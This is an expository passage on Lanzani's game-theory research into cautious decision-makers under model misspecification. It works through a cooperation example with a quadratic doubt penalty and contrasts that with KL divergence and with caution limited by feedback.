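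When λ is small, the value of an action is roughly its average payoff minus λ/2 times the variance of that payoff. Caution favours actions whose payoffs depend less on what the newcomer does. In Lanzani's applications, this corrects some mistakes and worsens others. Caution leads the workers who mistake a progressive income tax for a flat one to work less, which brings them closer to the right amount. Lanzani cites a study in which about 40% of people held this kind of belief about taxes but 20% fewer acted on it. But caution makes the buyer who overlooks the link between price and quality even less willing to trade, because not trading is the safe choice.

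A cautious player can give up cooperation even when it correctly expects the other player to cooperate. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* gives an example in which one action yields 1 if the other player cooperates and 0 otherwise, while another always yields 0.5. The player expects cooperation with certainty but also considers any lower probability p, adding a penalty of k(1 − p)² to the expected payoff p. It values the first action at the lowest such sum. With k = 1, that value is 0.75, so the player cooperates. With k below 0.5, the value is k, so the player takes the safe 0.5.

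The result depends on how the player measures distance from its hypothesis. With KL divergence, the penalty for doubting a prediction made with certainty is infinite, so the player would keep cooperating. The player would still be affected if the other player cooperated only most of the time, as the newcomers in these examples do.

The same thesis also analyses a narrower kind of caution, in which players worry only about possibilities that the feedback from an action could not distinguish from their hypotheses. If players also see their own payoffs, greater caution never destroys an equilibrium and may create new ones. A player knows what its usual action earns, so caution can lower only the value of the alternatives. Greater caution would make opening even less attractive to a host that has always guarded, but it would not give a host that has always been open any new reason to guard.
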